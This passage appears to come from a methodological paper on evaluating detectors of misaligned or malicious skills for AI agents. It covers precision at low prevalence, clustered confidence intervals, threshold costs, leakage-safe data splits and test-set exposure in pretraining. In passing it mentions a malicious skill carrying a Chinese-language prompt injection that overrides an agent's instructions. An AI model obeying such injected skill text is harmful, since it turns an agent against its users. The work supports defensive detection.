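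PL-HCL's figures are pessimistic, since its true false-positive rate may be well below the bound. At a prevalence of 0.16%, the test result is consistent with any precision from about 30% to 100%. Testing more aligned skills would narrow this range. To guarantee 90% precision at the same recall, the detector would have to raise no false alarms on about 3,900 aligned skills if prevalence is 1%, and on about 24,000 if it is 0.16%.

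The bound may also be too low for a real marketplace. Zhang and colleagues labelled 465 of the 1,150 aligned skills suspicious or malicious, and a marketplace probably has a much larger proportion of safe skills. If the bound is calculated from only the 685 safe, aligned skills, it rises to 0.44%. Precision could then be as low as 62% at 1% prevalence and 20% at 0.16% prevalence.

When a test does produce some false alarms, the uncertainty in precision depends on how large the error in the false-positive rate is relative to the rate itself. Brabec and colleagues give an example with a recall of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If each could be off by a tenth of its value, the range of possible precisions is at most 0.10 wide at any prevalence. If the error in the false-positive rate could instead be as large as half its value, or 0.05 percentage points, the range can be about 0.31 wide.

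### How rare misalignment is

The prevalence of 0.16% comes from *Do Not Mention This to the User*, in which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran suspicious skills in a sandbox and confirmed malicious behaviour in 157 of 98,380 skills. Because this is a rate of confirmed malice, it could overestimate or underestimate misalignment. If most of the 157 are aligned, as most malicious skills in PL-HCL's challenge set are, then malicious misalignment is rarer than 0.16%. But the 157 also exclude harmless skills with inaccurate descriptions, which would add to the overall rate of misalignment.

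In that study, Liu and colleagues confirmed 136 malicious skills among 73,193 on the SkillsMP registry (0.19%) and 21 among 25,187 on the skills.rest registry (0.08%). If misalignment were that rare, PL-HCL's lowest plausible precision would be about 33% at the SkillsMP rate and 18% at the skills.rest rate.

Broader definitions give very different rates. Fan and colleagues found at least one inconsistency in 67.4% of 488 skills from GitHub, even though they mostly left out undeclared behaviour. Meng and colleagues' detector had a precision of 86.85% on a set in which 319 of 633 skills were inconsistent, which implies that it wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 consistent ones. With the same error rates, its precision would be 93% at a prevalence of 67.4% and 6% at a prevalence of 1%.

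So the prevalence depends on what a marketplace counts as misalignment. A marketplace that wants every inaccurate description corrected might have to correct most of its catalogue, and the skills PL-HCL misses would then matter more than its false alarms. A marketplace that looks only for descriptions hiding an attack should expect a prevalence well under 1%.

### Uncertainty about recall

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error with every test score. For a proportion $\hat p$ of $n$ independent items it is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. PL-HCL caught 203 of 294 misaligned skills, so its recall is 0.69 with a standard error of 0.027, and the interval runs from about 0.64 to 0.74. (This formula is useless for the false-positive rate here, because with no false alarms it gives a standard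 error of zero.)

That interval has little effect on precision. At 1% prevalence and a false-positive rate of 0.26%, a recall of 0.64 instead of 0.69 lowers precision from 73% to 71%. The interval matters more for the share of misaligned skills that the detector misses, which would be between 26% and 36%.

Zhang and colleagues also report only one recall figure for all 294 misaligned skills, of which 196 are safe, 38 suspicious and 60 malicious. The 91 missed skills could include all 60 malicious ones or none, so recall on malicious, misaligned skills could be anything from 0% to 100%. At least 105 of the 196 safe ones (about 54%) must have been detected, because at most 98 of the 203 detections can be suspicious or malicious skills.

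If PL-HCL missed the same proportion of each group, it caught about 41 of the 60 malicious skills. Even then, the interval would run from about 0.57 to 0.81, more than twice as wide as the interval for all 294.

One published example gives a reason not to assume equal proportions. Zhang and colleagues describe a malicious skill that contains a Chinese-language prompt injection, which is text written to override the agent's instructions. Before training, the model's logit for "aligned" was 4.33 higher than its logit for "misaligned". After training, "misaligned" was ahead by only 0.13, compared with 1.50 for the harmless TypeScript skill described earlier. They present this as evidence that the detector responds to mismatches rather than to alarming words. That is a fair reading, but the result also means that an obvious attack only just crossed the threshold. Settling the matter would take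 a table of detections by severity rather than a single example.

The shortage of misaligned examples is often worse for detectors that monitor AI models. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) describes the typical situation as having many aligned examples and only a handful of misaligned ones. If a probe catches 7 of 10 misaligned replies, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is roughly 0.35 to 0.93. Adding thousands of aligned replies would make the estimate of its false-positive rate more precise but would not narrow this interval.

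### Related items count for less

All these intervals assume that the test items are independent, but skills often aren't. *Do Not Mention This to the User* attributes 54.1% of the 157 confirmed malicious skills, about 85, to a single actor who impersonated brands with a template. A detector will probably catch nearly all 85 or miss nearly all of them, depending on whether it recognises the template. Together they provide little more evidence than one skill would, yet they would determine more than half of the recall score.

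Milder resemblance between skills is common too. In *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026), 25.88% of 1,434,046 skills shared a description with at least one other record after the text was normalised. Zhang and colleagues removed duplicates and forks from their corpus, but two skills that one developer wrote from the same scaffold could both remain.

Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to such tests:

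$$\text{design effect}=1+\rho(\bar n-1),\qquad \text{effective sample size}=\frac{n}{\text{design effect}}.$$

Here $\bar n$ is the average family size and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a family. If the 294 misaligned skills came in families of three with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be 2. The skills would then count as 147 independent ones, and the interval for recall would widen to 0.62–0.77.

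In real tests, the information lost to related questions ranges from slight to severe. Miller found that accounting for related questions multiplied the standard error by 1.10 on one reading-comprehension test and by 3.05 on another. The second test was about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, intervals widened by 11% to 27%, but the ranking of the models stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

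One can get a suitable interval by resampling whole families, as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, does for any grouped items:

1. Assign every test item, aligned or misaligned, to a structural family. An item with no relatives forms a family of its own.
2. Draw families at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, and keep all the items of each family drawn.
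3. Calculate recall, the false-positive rate and precision at the prevalence of interest.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

Researchers who choose the threshold on the test set should choose it again in every resample. Huang and colleagues did this for SkillScreen's false-positive rate at 99% recall and got an interval of 13.5% to 37.0%, with an average of 22.6%. The interval is so wide because the threshold depends on the few malicious skills with the lowest scores.

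When comparing two detectors, researchers should use the same draws for both and record the difference for each draw. After PL-HCL training, Foundation-Sec-8B caught 12 more misaligned skills than Llama-3.1-8B, a difference of 4 percentage points. Treating the two results as separate samples gives that difference a margin of error of about 8 points, but both models were tested on the same skills. The difference would be convincing if Foundation-Sec-8B caught everything that Llama-3.1-8B did and 12 more, but the totals alone can't show whether it did.

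Resampling does not help here because there are no false positives among PL-HCL's aligned skills, so every resample has a false-positive rate of zero. A cautious alternative is to calculate the bound from the number of families instead of the number of skills. If the 1,150 aligned skills formed 400 equally large families, and every member of a family always got the same label, the bound would be 0.75%, and precision at 1% prevalence could be as low as 48%.

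Having many items but few families is also a problem for resampling. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum and says that clustered standard errors tend to be too small with fewer. In the test of SkillScreen on unfamiliar sources, 90 of the 545 benign skills came from a single template. SkillScreen flagged all 90, while GPT-5.5 flagged none. That template accounts for 16.5 percentage points of SkillScreen's 36.0% false-positive rate. The published interval of 32.4% to 39.7% comes from resampling individual records, so it greatly understates how much the rate could change with a different set of templates.

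### Choosing a threshold from costs

Let a miss cost $C_m$ and a false alarm $C_f$, and let $p$ be the probability that an item is misaligned. Passing the item has an expected cost of $pC_m$, and flagging it has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_f$. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

$$p>\frac{C_f}{C_f+C_m}.$$

If a miss is 20 times as costly as a false alarm, one should flag every item with a probability above 1/21, or 4.8%.

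A detector's score is rarely the right probability for the population being tested. Even a score that is accurate at one prevalence needs correcting at another, by multiplying the odds $p/(1-p)$ by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old. For example, suppose a detector that is accurate on a set with 20% misaligned items gives a skill a 90% probability of being misaligned. If only 1% of skills are misaligned, the corrected probability is 27%. This is still above the 4.8% cut-off, so the skill should be flagged. The equivalent cut-off for uncorrected scores is about 55%.

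Without reliable probabilities, one can compare thresholds directly by the number of extra false alarms for each extra catch:

$$\frac{\Delta f}{\Delta r}\times\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

Lowering SkillScreen's threshold from the default to those that Huang and colleagues fixed on validation data raises its average recall from 95.6% to 98.9% and its false-positive rate from 3.3% to 21.4%. For each extra malicious skill caught, this adds about 49 false alarms if 10% of skills are malicious, about 540 if 1% are, and about 3,400 if 0.16% are. At the 1% rate, with ten minutes per review, finding one more malicious skill takes about 90 hours of extra work. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the skill could do. A registry whose users keep passwords and payment details on the same machine might well decide that it is.

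Some misses do more harm than others, so recall by severity matters here too. Missing a skill that overstates its features may waste a few minutes of a user's time, whereas missing one that steals credentials can do far more harm. The sensible approach is to add up the expected harm from misses separately for safe, suspicious and malicious skills, but PL-HCL's published results don't allow this.

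Zhang and colleagues advise choosing the threshold on held-out validation data from the ecosystem where the detector will run. If prevalence differs between those data and the live population, evaluators can still take the recall and false-positive rate from the validation data, but they should use the live prevalence to calculate the expected loss from errors.

### When adjusting for prevalence helps

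Adjusted metrics help predict how much work a detector will create. The true prevalence is usually uncertain, so Brabec and colleagues recommend plotting precision or F1 over a range of prevalences, on a logarithmic scale, instead of reporting one value.

Adjusting for prevalence also helps compare results from different test sets. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes prevalence calibration, which recalculates precision as if all classes were equally common. For two classes, the result is $r/(r+f)$. Precision falls from 86.9% to 86.7% for Meng and colleagues' detector and from 99.0% to 96.7% for SkillScreen, so part of the gap came from the larger share of malicious skills in SkillScreen's test. The two detectors still detect different things, and precision calculated for equally common classes is a poor guide to performance where misalignment is rare.

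Researchers have disagreed about whether to change the test set to match the real prevalence. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (Brabec and Machlica, 2018) advised making the test set resemble the real distribution as closely as possible, and offered adjusted precision for cases where this is impractical. Brabec and colleagues later rejected resampling to match the real prevalence. They took an image test set with one positive per thousand and randomly removed negatives until one in a hundred was positive. Thirty such subsets of 5,000 images each gave noticeably different precision-recall curves. Keeping all the data and adjusting the precision formula avoids this noise. For PL-HCL, matching a prevalence of 1% would mean keeping all the aligned skills and only 12 of the 294 misaligned ones, which would make its recall almost impossible to measure.

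Adjusting for prevalence cannot correct for a change in the kind of items within a class. SkillScreen's high-recall thresholds flagged 8% to 11% of benign skills in the validation data, but 56% to 64% of benign skills from new sources. At 1% prevalence, the precision calculated from the validation figures would be about 9%, while the precision on skills from the new sources would be less than 2%.

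## How to split the data so that related items stay together

How researchers split a dataset determines which similarities between training and test items a detector can exploit. If near-copies of a skill land on both sides of the split, the detector can label the test copy correctly by memorizing the training copy, and its score will overstate how well it handles unfamiliar skills. SkillScreen's validation data poorly predicted its false-positive rate on new sources. Of the 169 benign skills Huang and colleagues used to set its threshold, 165 came from a single collection that also supplied most of the benign training skills.

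### Units of separation

Researchers can keep items together by text, by origin or by date. Each choice blocks a different leak and lets others through.

| Unit | Items that stay together | Leak it blocks | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | Identical files | Verbatim copies | A copy with one extra blank line |
| Normalised text | Files that match after clean-up of spacing and formatting | Reformatted copies | Edited copies, filled-in templates |
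| Structural family | Items that share most of their text or scaffold | Edited copies and templates | An author's habits, thorough rewrites |
| Repository | Everything in one repository | Sibling skills and shared scripts | Copies in other repositories |
| Author | Everything one account owns | The author's style | Copies by others, second accounts |
| Source | Everything from one marketplace, dataset or generator | Conventions of collecting and labelling | Texts that occur in several sources |
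| Date | Everything before or after a cut-off | Use of later information | Later copies of earlier items |

The first three units are nested, since identical files also match after clean-up and normally fall into one family. The others don't nest with them. One repository can hold skills from several families, so a split by family separates skills from the same repository. A template can also spread through dozens of repositories, in which case a split by repository separates copies from their originals.

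Removing duplicate texts can still leave many related items in a dataset. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) merged 8,414 records of malicious skills from 11 public collections. Exact matching reduced them to 7,562 texts, and normalising the text removed only 23 more, leaving 7,539. Grouping these by structural similarity produced 4,588 families. Splitting the 7,539 texts at random would therefore place members of many families in both the training and test sets.

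Holding out whole sources doesn't guarantee that the test texts differ from the training texts. Counted separately, the 11 collections contain 7,741 unique malicious texts, about 200 of which repeat a text in another collection. Wang and colleagues removed eight texts that linked their held-out sources to the training sources. They also found 34 texts that one collection labelled malicious and another benign. Splitting the data differently can't fix contradictory labels, and they excluded all 34 texts from the tests.

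Splitting by date imitates deployment most closely, because a deployed detector has to classify skills newer than its training data. Later skills may copy earlier ones, but that also happens in deployment. Zhang and colleagues collected their whole corpus between 15 and 17 April 2026, so splitting it by date would have to rely on the dates when developers published the files.

The unit to split by should depend on how people will use the detector. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) describes software for biomedical data that can split by patient, laboratory batch, study or time, and argues that these splits are not interchangeable because each suits a different kind of dependence between measurements. The same applies to skills. A marketplace that screens uploads from developers it already knows can reasonably let the same developers appear in both the training and test sets, but a company that sells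 one detector to many marketplaces should hold out whole sources.

A feature can reveal the label even when the data are grouped correctly. Korkmaz simulated 40 patients with three measurements each and always kept a patient's measurements together. A model trained on mostly meaningless features had an AUROC of 0.54, close to chance. Adding a feature computed from each patient's own labels raised the AUROC to 0.92 with the same split. For skills, a marketplace's "removed for abuse" flag would have the same effect. Anything researchers fit to data, such as a vocabulary or a scaling factor, should also come from the training portion alone. Huang and colleagues did this for the vocabulary of their word-frequency classifier.

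### One procedure for all stages

The following procedure combines several units and fixes the split before training begins:

1. List every item that any stage will use: unlabelled packages, validation and test packages, the challenge set, and the labelled examples in the final prompt.
2. Link two items if they have the same normalised text, if their similarity reaches a chosen threshold, or if they come from the same repository.
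3. Find the connected groups. Two items belong to one group if a chain of links joins them, however long the chain is.
4. Remove every group that contains a challenge item from the training, validation and internal test data.
5. Assign each remaining group once, at random, to training, validation or test, and record the assignment.
6. Only then build the short and full views, choose metadata donors and create the mismatched examples, all separately within each split.

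Step 3 uses whole groups because package X can resemble Y, and Y can resemble Z, even if X and Z have little in common. If X is in the training set and Z is in the test set, Y will be separated from a package it resembles, whichever set it is in. The only way to avoid this is to keep all three in the same set.

Step 5 matters for a detector with several rounds of training. Write $g(x)$ for the group of package $x$ and $a$ for the recorded assignment. The training set of round $k$ is then

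$$T_k=\{x : a(g(x))=\text{train and } x \text{ fits the token limit of round } k\}.$$

A package may drop out of a round because it is too long, but it can never move from training to test.

A toy example with six packages shows the steps. Package A is in the challenge set, and B to F are in the corpus. The table lists the pairs that have something in common. All other pairs have a similarity below 0.4 and come from different repositories.

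| Pair | What they share | Text similarity |
|---|---|---:|
| A and B | The same PDF instructions, which another owner uploaded under a new name | 0.97 |
| B and C | A repository, though they do different tasks | 0.20 |
| D and E | A weather template with different places filled in | 0.74 |
| C and D | Standard headings | 0.45 |
| E and F | Standard headings | 0.42 |

With a similarity threshold of 0.7, the links are A–B, B–C and D–E, and the groups are {A, B, C}, {D, E} and {F}. A is a challenge item, so B and C are removed from the corpus. If the random draw puts {D, E} in the training set and {F} in the test set, they stay there for both rounds of continued pretraining and both rounds of contrastive training. F's metadata must not appear in a mismatched version of D or E.

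A threshold of 0.4 adds the links C–D and E–F, which join all six packages into a single group. F has nothing in common with A, but a chain of weak resemblances connects them. Because the group contains A, the procedure deletes the entire corpus. A threshold of 0.8 separates D from E, so the two could end up on different sides of the split.

Real skills are prone to such chains because many share headings and boilerplate. It helps to strip common headings before comparing texts and to inspect the largest group, where wrong merges are easiest to see. Linking skills by repository can also cause wrong merges, since a repository that collects thousands of skills from many authors would put them all in one group. It may be better to link skills in such a repository only when they have the same author.

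No statistical test gives the right similarity threshold. Korkmaz points out that near-duplicate detection depends on choices about how to represent items, what counts as a match and how similar two items must be. Wang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.68, which produced an average of 1.6 texts per family. They then had a language model review 72 pairs sampled from within families, without telling it how the pairs had been formed. Because every pair came from within a family, such a review can reveal texts that were wrongly grouped together but not related texts that the threshold failed to link. Reviewing pairs just below the threshold would check for such missed links.

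### What PL-HCL's controls catch

Zhang and colleagues excluded a skill only if its owner, repository name and skill name all matched. In the toy example, this rule would exclude A but keep B, which has a different owner, and C, which has a different repository. It would also keep all the other skills in A's repository, because they have different names. If a developer wrote ten skills from one scaffold, one could be in the challenge set and the other nine in training.

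Removing duplicates and forks of the packages the researchers kept should catch many copies with a new owner. But GitHub records a fork only when someone uses its fork function, so it has no such record when someone downloads a skill and uploads it to a new repository. A fork of a challenge skill could also have stayed in training if the researchers removed the challenge skills first, because the original would no longer have been in the corpus.

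About a quarter of the skills in *Skills Are Not Islands* shared a description with another record, so copies are common enough for this to matter. The first round of continued pretraining used only about a tenth of the packages that fit its token limit, so the researchers could have excluded every repository and owner in the challenge set and still had plenty of data. Without retraining, they could also report recall separately for challenge skills that have near relatives in the training corpus.

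A manifest records each package's owner, repository, path, token count and filtering decisions, so others can trace the package to its origin. Adding each package's structural family and assigned split would also let them check that related packages are in the same split. Zhang and colleagues describe releasing a corpus with content hashes, which help to find identical files but not edited ones.

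The researchers also divided the packages into two pools of about the same size, one for building the splits and one kept unseen, and drew each metadata donor from the same pool as its anchor. This isolates the unseen pool from training, but it does not by itself isolate the internal test split, because the first pool contains training, validation and test packages. Isolating the test split as well requires drawing each donor from the same split as its anchor.

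The researchers built the pools for the two training rounds separately, and it is unclear whether each package kept its assignment from one round to the next. About 95% of the packages that fit the second round's limit also fit the first's. Within a round, continued pretraining and contrastive training start from the same split.

The first round's pool had 120,812 packages, of which 96,762 (80%) were in the training split. If the researchers drew a fresh split for the second round, a test package that is also in this pool would have an 80% chance of having been in the first round's training split. Continued pretraining used a quarter of that split, so the chance that the model read the package's short view would be 20%.

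Contrastive training would expose many more of them, because Zhang and colleagues apparently kept a quarter of the contrastive examples rather than a quarter of the packages. They used 204,439 examples, exactly a quarter of the original 817,757, and 24,315 of these were matched examples, slightly more than a quarter of the original 96,762. Each anchor originally had about 8.5 examples, so the chance that all of them were left out is about $0.75^{8.5}$, or 9%, and about 91% of anchors would have appeared at least once.

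The table gives the resulting percentages of second-round test packages that are short enough for the first round. The right-hand column assumes that the researchers also redrew the unseen pool.

| Exposure in the first round | Same unseen pool | New unseen pool |
|---|---:|---:|
| In the training split | 80% | 40% |
| Read in continued pretraining | 20% | 10% |
| Used as an anchor in contrastive training | 73% | 37% |

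If each package kept its assignment, all six figures are zero. Comparing the two lists of package names would show whether this is the case and take only a few minutes.

Any such overlap would affect only the internal tests, in which the model predicts held-out skill text and distinguishes matched examples from artificial mismatches. Llama-3.1-8B classified 98.6% of the second round's test examples correctly, and some of that accuracy could come from memorization. The challenge set was outside both pools, so such overlap doesn't affect its macro-F1 of 0.87 to 0.89, though copies and siblings that the exclusion rule misses could.

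### How much the split changes the score

Wang and colleagues tested the same detectors on three splits of 9,740 skills, 7,505 of them malicious. The first split is random, the second keeps each family of malicious skills on one side of the split, and the third holds out three whole sources. Huang and colleagues tested SkillScreen on the second and third splits and on a random split balanced by source. The table compares SkillScreen with the word-frequency classifier, the best of the benchmark's text detectors.

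| Split | Macro-F1, word-frequency classifier | False-positive rate at 99% recall, SkillScreen |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random | 0.932 | 6.6% |
| Malicious families kept together | 0.916 | 22.6% |
| Whole sources held out | 0.665 | 50.5% |

Keeping families together hardly changes the classifier's macro-F1 but more than triples SkillScreen's false-positive rate at 99% recall. The results differ mostly because the metrics differ. At its default threshold, SkillScreen's recall falls only from 98.1% on the random split to 95.6% on the family split. But if a small group of unfamiliar attacks gets low scores, reaching 99% recall can require a threshold low enough to flag many more benign skills. The false-positive rate on the random split is also imprecise, with an interval of 2.4–13.5%.

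The family split also spreads some related skills across the training and test sets, because Wang and colleagues grouped only the malicious skills. For example, SkillScreen flagged all 90 benign skills from one template when it had not trained on their source. The family split puts 70 of them in training, 7 in validation and 13 in the test set, so training on the template probably lowers SkillScreen's false-positive rate on that split. Grouping the benign skills in the same way would remove that advantage.

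The source-disjoint split is stricter about collecting and labelling conventions, but it allows attacks from the same family to appear in both training and test data. Of the 839 malicious skills in the source-disjoint test set, 322 (38%) belong to 30 families that also occur in training, because different collections contain variants of the same attacks. To block both leaks, one could hold out the sources and then delete those 30 families from the training data.

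Deleting them would probably change little at the default threshold. SkillScreen caught 97.8% of the test skills whose families it had seen and 97.0% of the others. On the random split, where half of the malicious test skills had relatives in training, the figures were 98.8% and 97.4%. A difference of one or two points barely changes macro-F1, but it can still move the threshold needed to reach 99% recall.

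### Leakage or a real change in the data

The fall from 0.916 to 0.665 doesn't show how much leakage inflated the earlier score, because a new source also brings new topics, writing conventions and labelling rules. Wang and colleagues accept this and describe the source-disjoint test as a measure of stress from several factors that they cannot separate. The score of 0.665 is still a fair estimate of performance on those three sources.

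The pattern of errors supports the objection. The classifier still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills from the held-out sources. Its recall should have collapsed there if it had mainly been remembering attacks. Its false-positive rate rose from 9.4% on the random split to 62.4% on the held-out sources, and 293 of its 340 false alarms came from one collection of benign skills that describe security tools. The smaller share of malicious skills in the held-out sources doesn't explain the drop in macro-F1, because with its random-split error rates the classifier would still score about 0.94 on that class mix.

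GPT-5.5 provides a useful control because, without examples in its prompt, it learned nothing from the benchmark's training portion. A change in its score between the two splits must come from the test items. On the AUROC figures that Huang and colleagues report, it lost less than the trained detectors:

| Detector | AUROC, families kept together | AUROC, sources held out | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
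| GPT-5.5, no examples | 0.950 | 0.914 | −0.036 |
| SkillScreen | 0.992 | 0.916 | −0.076 |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.977 | 0.809 | −0.168 |

GPT-5.5's recall at its default threshold also fell, from 72.1% to 42.8%, so the attacks in the held-out sources are harder to recognise even for a model that wasn't trained on the other sources. The trained detectors lost more, which suggests that their performance also depended partly on being tested on the sources they were trained on. The comparison is rough, because items that are hard for GPT-5.5 may not be hard for a word-frequency model, and some of these public skills may have been in GPT-5.5's pretraining data.

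It is hard to say whether a detector's familiarity with a source counts as leakage or as legitimate knowledge. Six of the 11 collections supplied no benign skills to the final benchmark. Guessing the more common label in each skill's collection would give a macro-F1 of roughly 0.6 on the whole benchmark, compared with 0.44 for always answering "malicious". The researchers did not give their detectors the source names, but wording and layout can reveal the source, and recognising it helps a detector on a random split. Balancing the training data reduced the word-frequency classifier's false-positive rate on new sources from 62.4% to 43.3%, which suggests that the composition of the training data caused some of the false positives. Adding benign training skills from more sources would probably help more than adding attacks.

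The family split doesn't isolate the effect of leakage either, because keeping families whole also changed the mix of sources. MalSkillBench supplies 37% of the malicious skills in the training set but 64% in the test set, while SkillTrustBench supplies 45% in the training set and 22% in the test set. About 90% of the test families have only one member. SkillScreen's rise from 6.6% to 22.6% may therefore be partly due to more unusual attacks in the test set, as well as to removing related skills from training.

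*How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (Shulman, 2026) isolates the effect of leakage in another field, the identification of drones by their radio signals. Researchers in that field usually have a few long recordings, which they cut into many short segments. In Shulman's simulation, each segment has 20 features, only one of which indicates the class, and the best possible classifier would be right 65% of the time on a new recording. The other features contain background noise that is specific to the recording and unrelated to the class. Shulman trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on eight recordings per class and compared two tests that differed only in whether segments of one recording could appear in both the training and test sets.

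| Strength of the recording's background | Balanced accuracy, segments split at random | Balanced accuracy, recordings kept together |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.628 | 0.617 |
| 1 | 0.903 | 0.566 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.515 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.497 |

With no distinctive background, both tests give nearly the same accuracy, close to the true limit. A useless classifier looks perfect on the random split when the background is strong. The gap between the two tests then reaches 0.5, more than the 0.35 between the true limit and perfect accuracy, because the classifier learned to recognise recordings and missed the one useful feature. Leakage is therefore worst when the task is hard and the groups are easy to recognise.

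Shulman also varied the number of recordings per class and found that adding more helped only slowly. With 32 per class, the random split still gave an accuracy of 0.972, compared with 0.543 when each recording's data stayed together.

Shulman then tested real recordings of two types of drone and changed the grouping one step at a time. Macro-F1 was 0.739 with segments split at random, 0.527 with each file kept together, and 0.524 with the two receivers' files of the same flight also kept together. Almost all the inflation therefore came from having segments of the same file in both the training and test sets. In the main comparison, the estimate with files from the same flight kept together was 0.455, with a published interval of 0.439–0.470. There were only four flights per type, and the interval comes from resampling segments, so it doesn't measure how much the result might change with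 a different set of eight flights.

The same approach would work for skills. An evaluator would fix the test set and train the detector twice, once with relatives of the test skills in the training data and once with those relatives replaced by the same number of unrelated skills from the same sources. Because the test items, sources and amount of data stay the same, the difference in score would measure the effect of the relatives. The evaluator could then repeat the comparison, defining relatives as skills from the same repository and then as skills by the same author, to find out which groupings affect the score.

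*LatentTriad* (Yu, Liu et al., 2026) comes close to this design in a controlled study. Its detector reads a language model's internal activations after the model has processed a task and a skill, but before it writes anything. The study used 800 examples from ten domains, each expressed in natural language, Python, JSON or a mixture. In every test the researchers held out whole domains, so that variants of one example stayed together. When training included all four forms, AUROCs at the two most informative positions ranged from 0.989 to 1.000. When the researchers also held out the form used in the test, AUROCs at the final position in the text ranged from 0.901 to 1.000. The domains were new in both cases, so most of the difference should come from the unfamiliar form.

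In their main test on 5,830 packages from five sources, Yu and colleagues report an F1 of 99.0% to 99.2% pooled over all packages, depending on the underlying language model, and 93.0% to 94.6% averaged over the sources with equal weight. The gap is wider for AgentLens, a competing probe that they ran on Llama-3.1-8B, which scores about 97% pooled and 79.5% averaged over sources. Even without leakage, a large, easy source can therefore keep the pooled F1 high when results on small sources are poor.

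With Llama-3.1-8B, LatentTriad's average over sources is 94.4%, with an interval of 92.1% to 96.5% from resampling linked groups of packages. Because every resample comes from the same five sources, the interval doesn't show how much the average would change with five others. For a detector meant for new marketplaces, the F1 on each source when that source is held out of training would be more informative than either average.

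## What happens when test items appear in continued pretraining

Even after researchers remove exact matches, a copy of a challenge skill can remain in the continued pretraining corpus under a new owner or name. Its effect on the final score depends on whether the model was also trained on a label, how often it was trained on the item, and what training followed.

### Three kinds of exposure

During continued pretraining, the model reads a text of $T$ tokens, $x_1,\dots,x_T$, and training reduces the loss

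$$-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The loss rewards only what helps to predict these tokens, so the possible leak depends on what the text contains:

- Unlabelled exposure means that the text includes the package but nothing about whether it is aligned. Besides the wording, the model learns to expect these instructions after this description. For a misaligned skill, this could make the mismatch look normal and the skill harder to detect.
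- Labelled exposure means that a label or verdict appears near the item, as in a scanner report, a "verified" badge or a benchmark file with answers. The loss then includes the term $-\log p(\text{verdict}\mid\text{item})$, so training directly raises the probability of that verdict. In PL-HCL's final test, a memorised verdict in a similar format could decide which label the model gives.
- Base-model exposure happens during the original pretraining, before the detector's developers obtain the model. The text may or may not include labels, and it may recur on many websites. The developers usually can't search this text, let alone remove anything from it.

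After a challenge package is removed, other packages may still contain verdicts about it. For example, a skill for security audits might include a sample report that names malicious skills. Zhang and colleagues' exclusion rule filters text only by the package it comes from, so it misses mentions in other packages. Searching the corpus for the names of challenge skills near words such as "malicious" would find some of these.

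However, remembering which skills are malicious would hardly help a model predict PL-HCL's misalignment labels, because safe and malicious skills in the challenge set are misaligned about equally often. That memory would be a serious leak for a detector of malicious skills, such as SkillScreen.

### Test text without labels

RAFT, a benchmark for text classification with few labelled examples, published its test texts without labels and encouraged participants to pretrain on them. *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (Dubey, 2024) tested whether this practice inflates scores.

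The experiment covered 25 classification tasks, such as detecting spam or sorting news by topic. For each task, Dubey drew 50 or 100 labelled training texts, between 50 and 500 test texts, and an independent set of unlabelled texts of the same size as the test set. Each language model then went through three versions of the training:

- no continued pretraining;
- continued pretraining on the independent texts;
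- continued pretraining on the test texts, without their labels.

In all three versions, the model was then fine-tuned on the same labelled texts and scored on the same test set. The difference in accuracy between pretraining on independent text and no pretraining is the benefit of pretraining. The difference between pretraining on test text and pretraining on independent text is the bias from using test text. Dubey repeated the procedure with 20 to 100 fresh samples per task and setting, and evaluated 81,000 fine-tuned versions of BERT and GPT-2, two small language models. The table gives the average change in accuracy over all tasks, in percentage points.

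| Labelled texts | Texts read in pretraining | BERT, benefit | BERT, bias | GPT-2, benefit | GPT-2, bias |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 50 | 4.1 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 100 | 3.9 | 0.18 | 4.1 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 200 | 3.9 | −0.39 | 4.4 | −0.05 |
| 50 | 500 | 3.5 | 0.48 | 4.6 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 50 | 6.2 | −0.08 | 2.2 | −0.05 |
| 100 | 100 | 6.1 | −0.37 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 200 | 4.1 | 0.33 | 6.3 | −0.01 |
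| 100 | 500 | 6.1 | −0.16 | 3.9 | −0.21 |

Pretraining helped in every setting, by 2.2 to 6.3 points. Pretraining on the test texts instead of independent ones made no consistent difference. The 16 estimates of this bias average 0.01 points, with seven positive and nine negative. Dubey also found no sign of a bias limited to certain tasks. Averaged over the settings, 12 tasks had a positive bias and 13 a negative one, all smaller than one point. A few tasks showed a bias of 3 points or more with BERT in some setting, but these biases were not consistent across settings.

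One pass over the unlabelled texts may have been too few for the models to memorise them, so Dubey trained GPT-2 for two. The loss on those texts fell by a further 20% on average, but accuracy dropped below that of GPT-2 without this pretraining, a sign of overfitting. The drop was about the same whether the model had trained on test texts or independent ones.

The experiment with Mistral 7B, a larger model, is closer to PL-HCL's final test. The unlabelled texts came with instructions that listed the possible answers, and the model then classified 100 test texts per task without training on labelled examples. Again, pretraining raised accuracy, and pretraining on test texts gave no advantage over pretraining on independent texts. Joining eight texts into one long training sequence did not change this.

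*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) found a similar contrast between labelled and unlabelled leaks in tabular data. Using unlabelled test rows to rescale the features lowered AUROC by an average of 0.01 percentage points, and using them to fill in missing values lowered it by an average of 0.11. Copying 20% of the test rows into the training set with their labels raised it by 1.52 points. The study used simple classifiers such as random forests, so it supports the distinction only by analogy.

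Dubey's result makes a large effect from unlabelled text less likely, but four differences limit what it can establish for PL-HCL:

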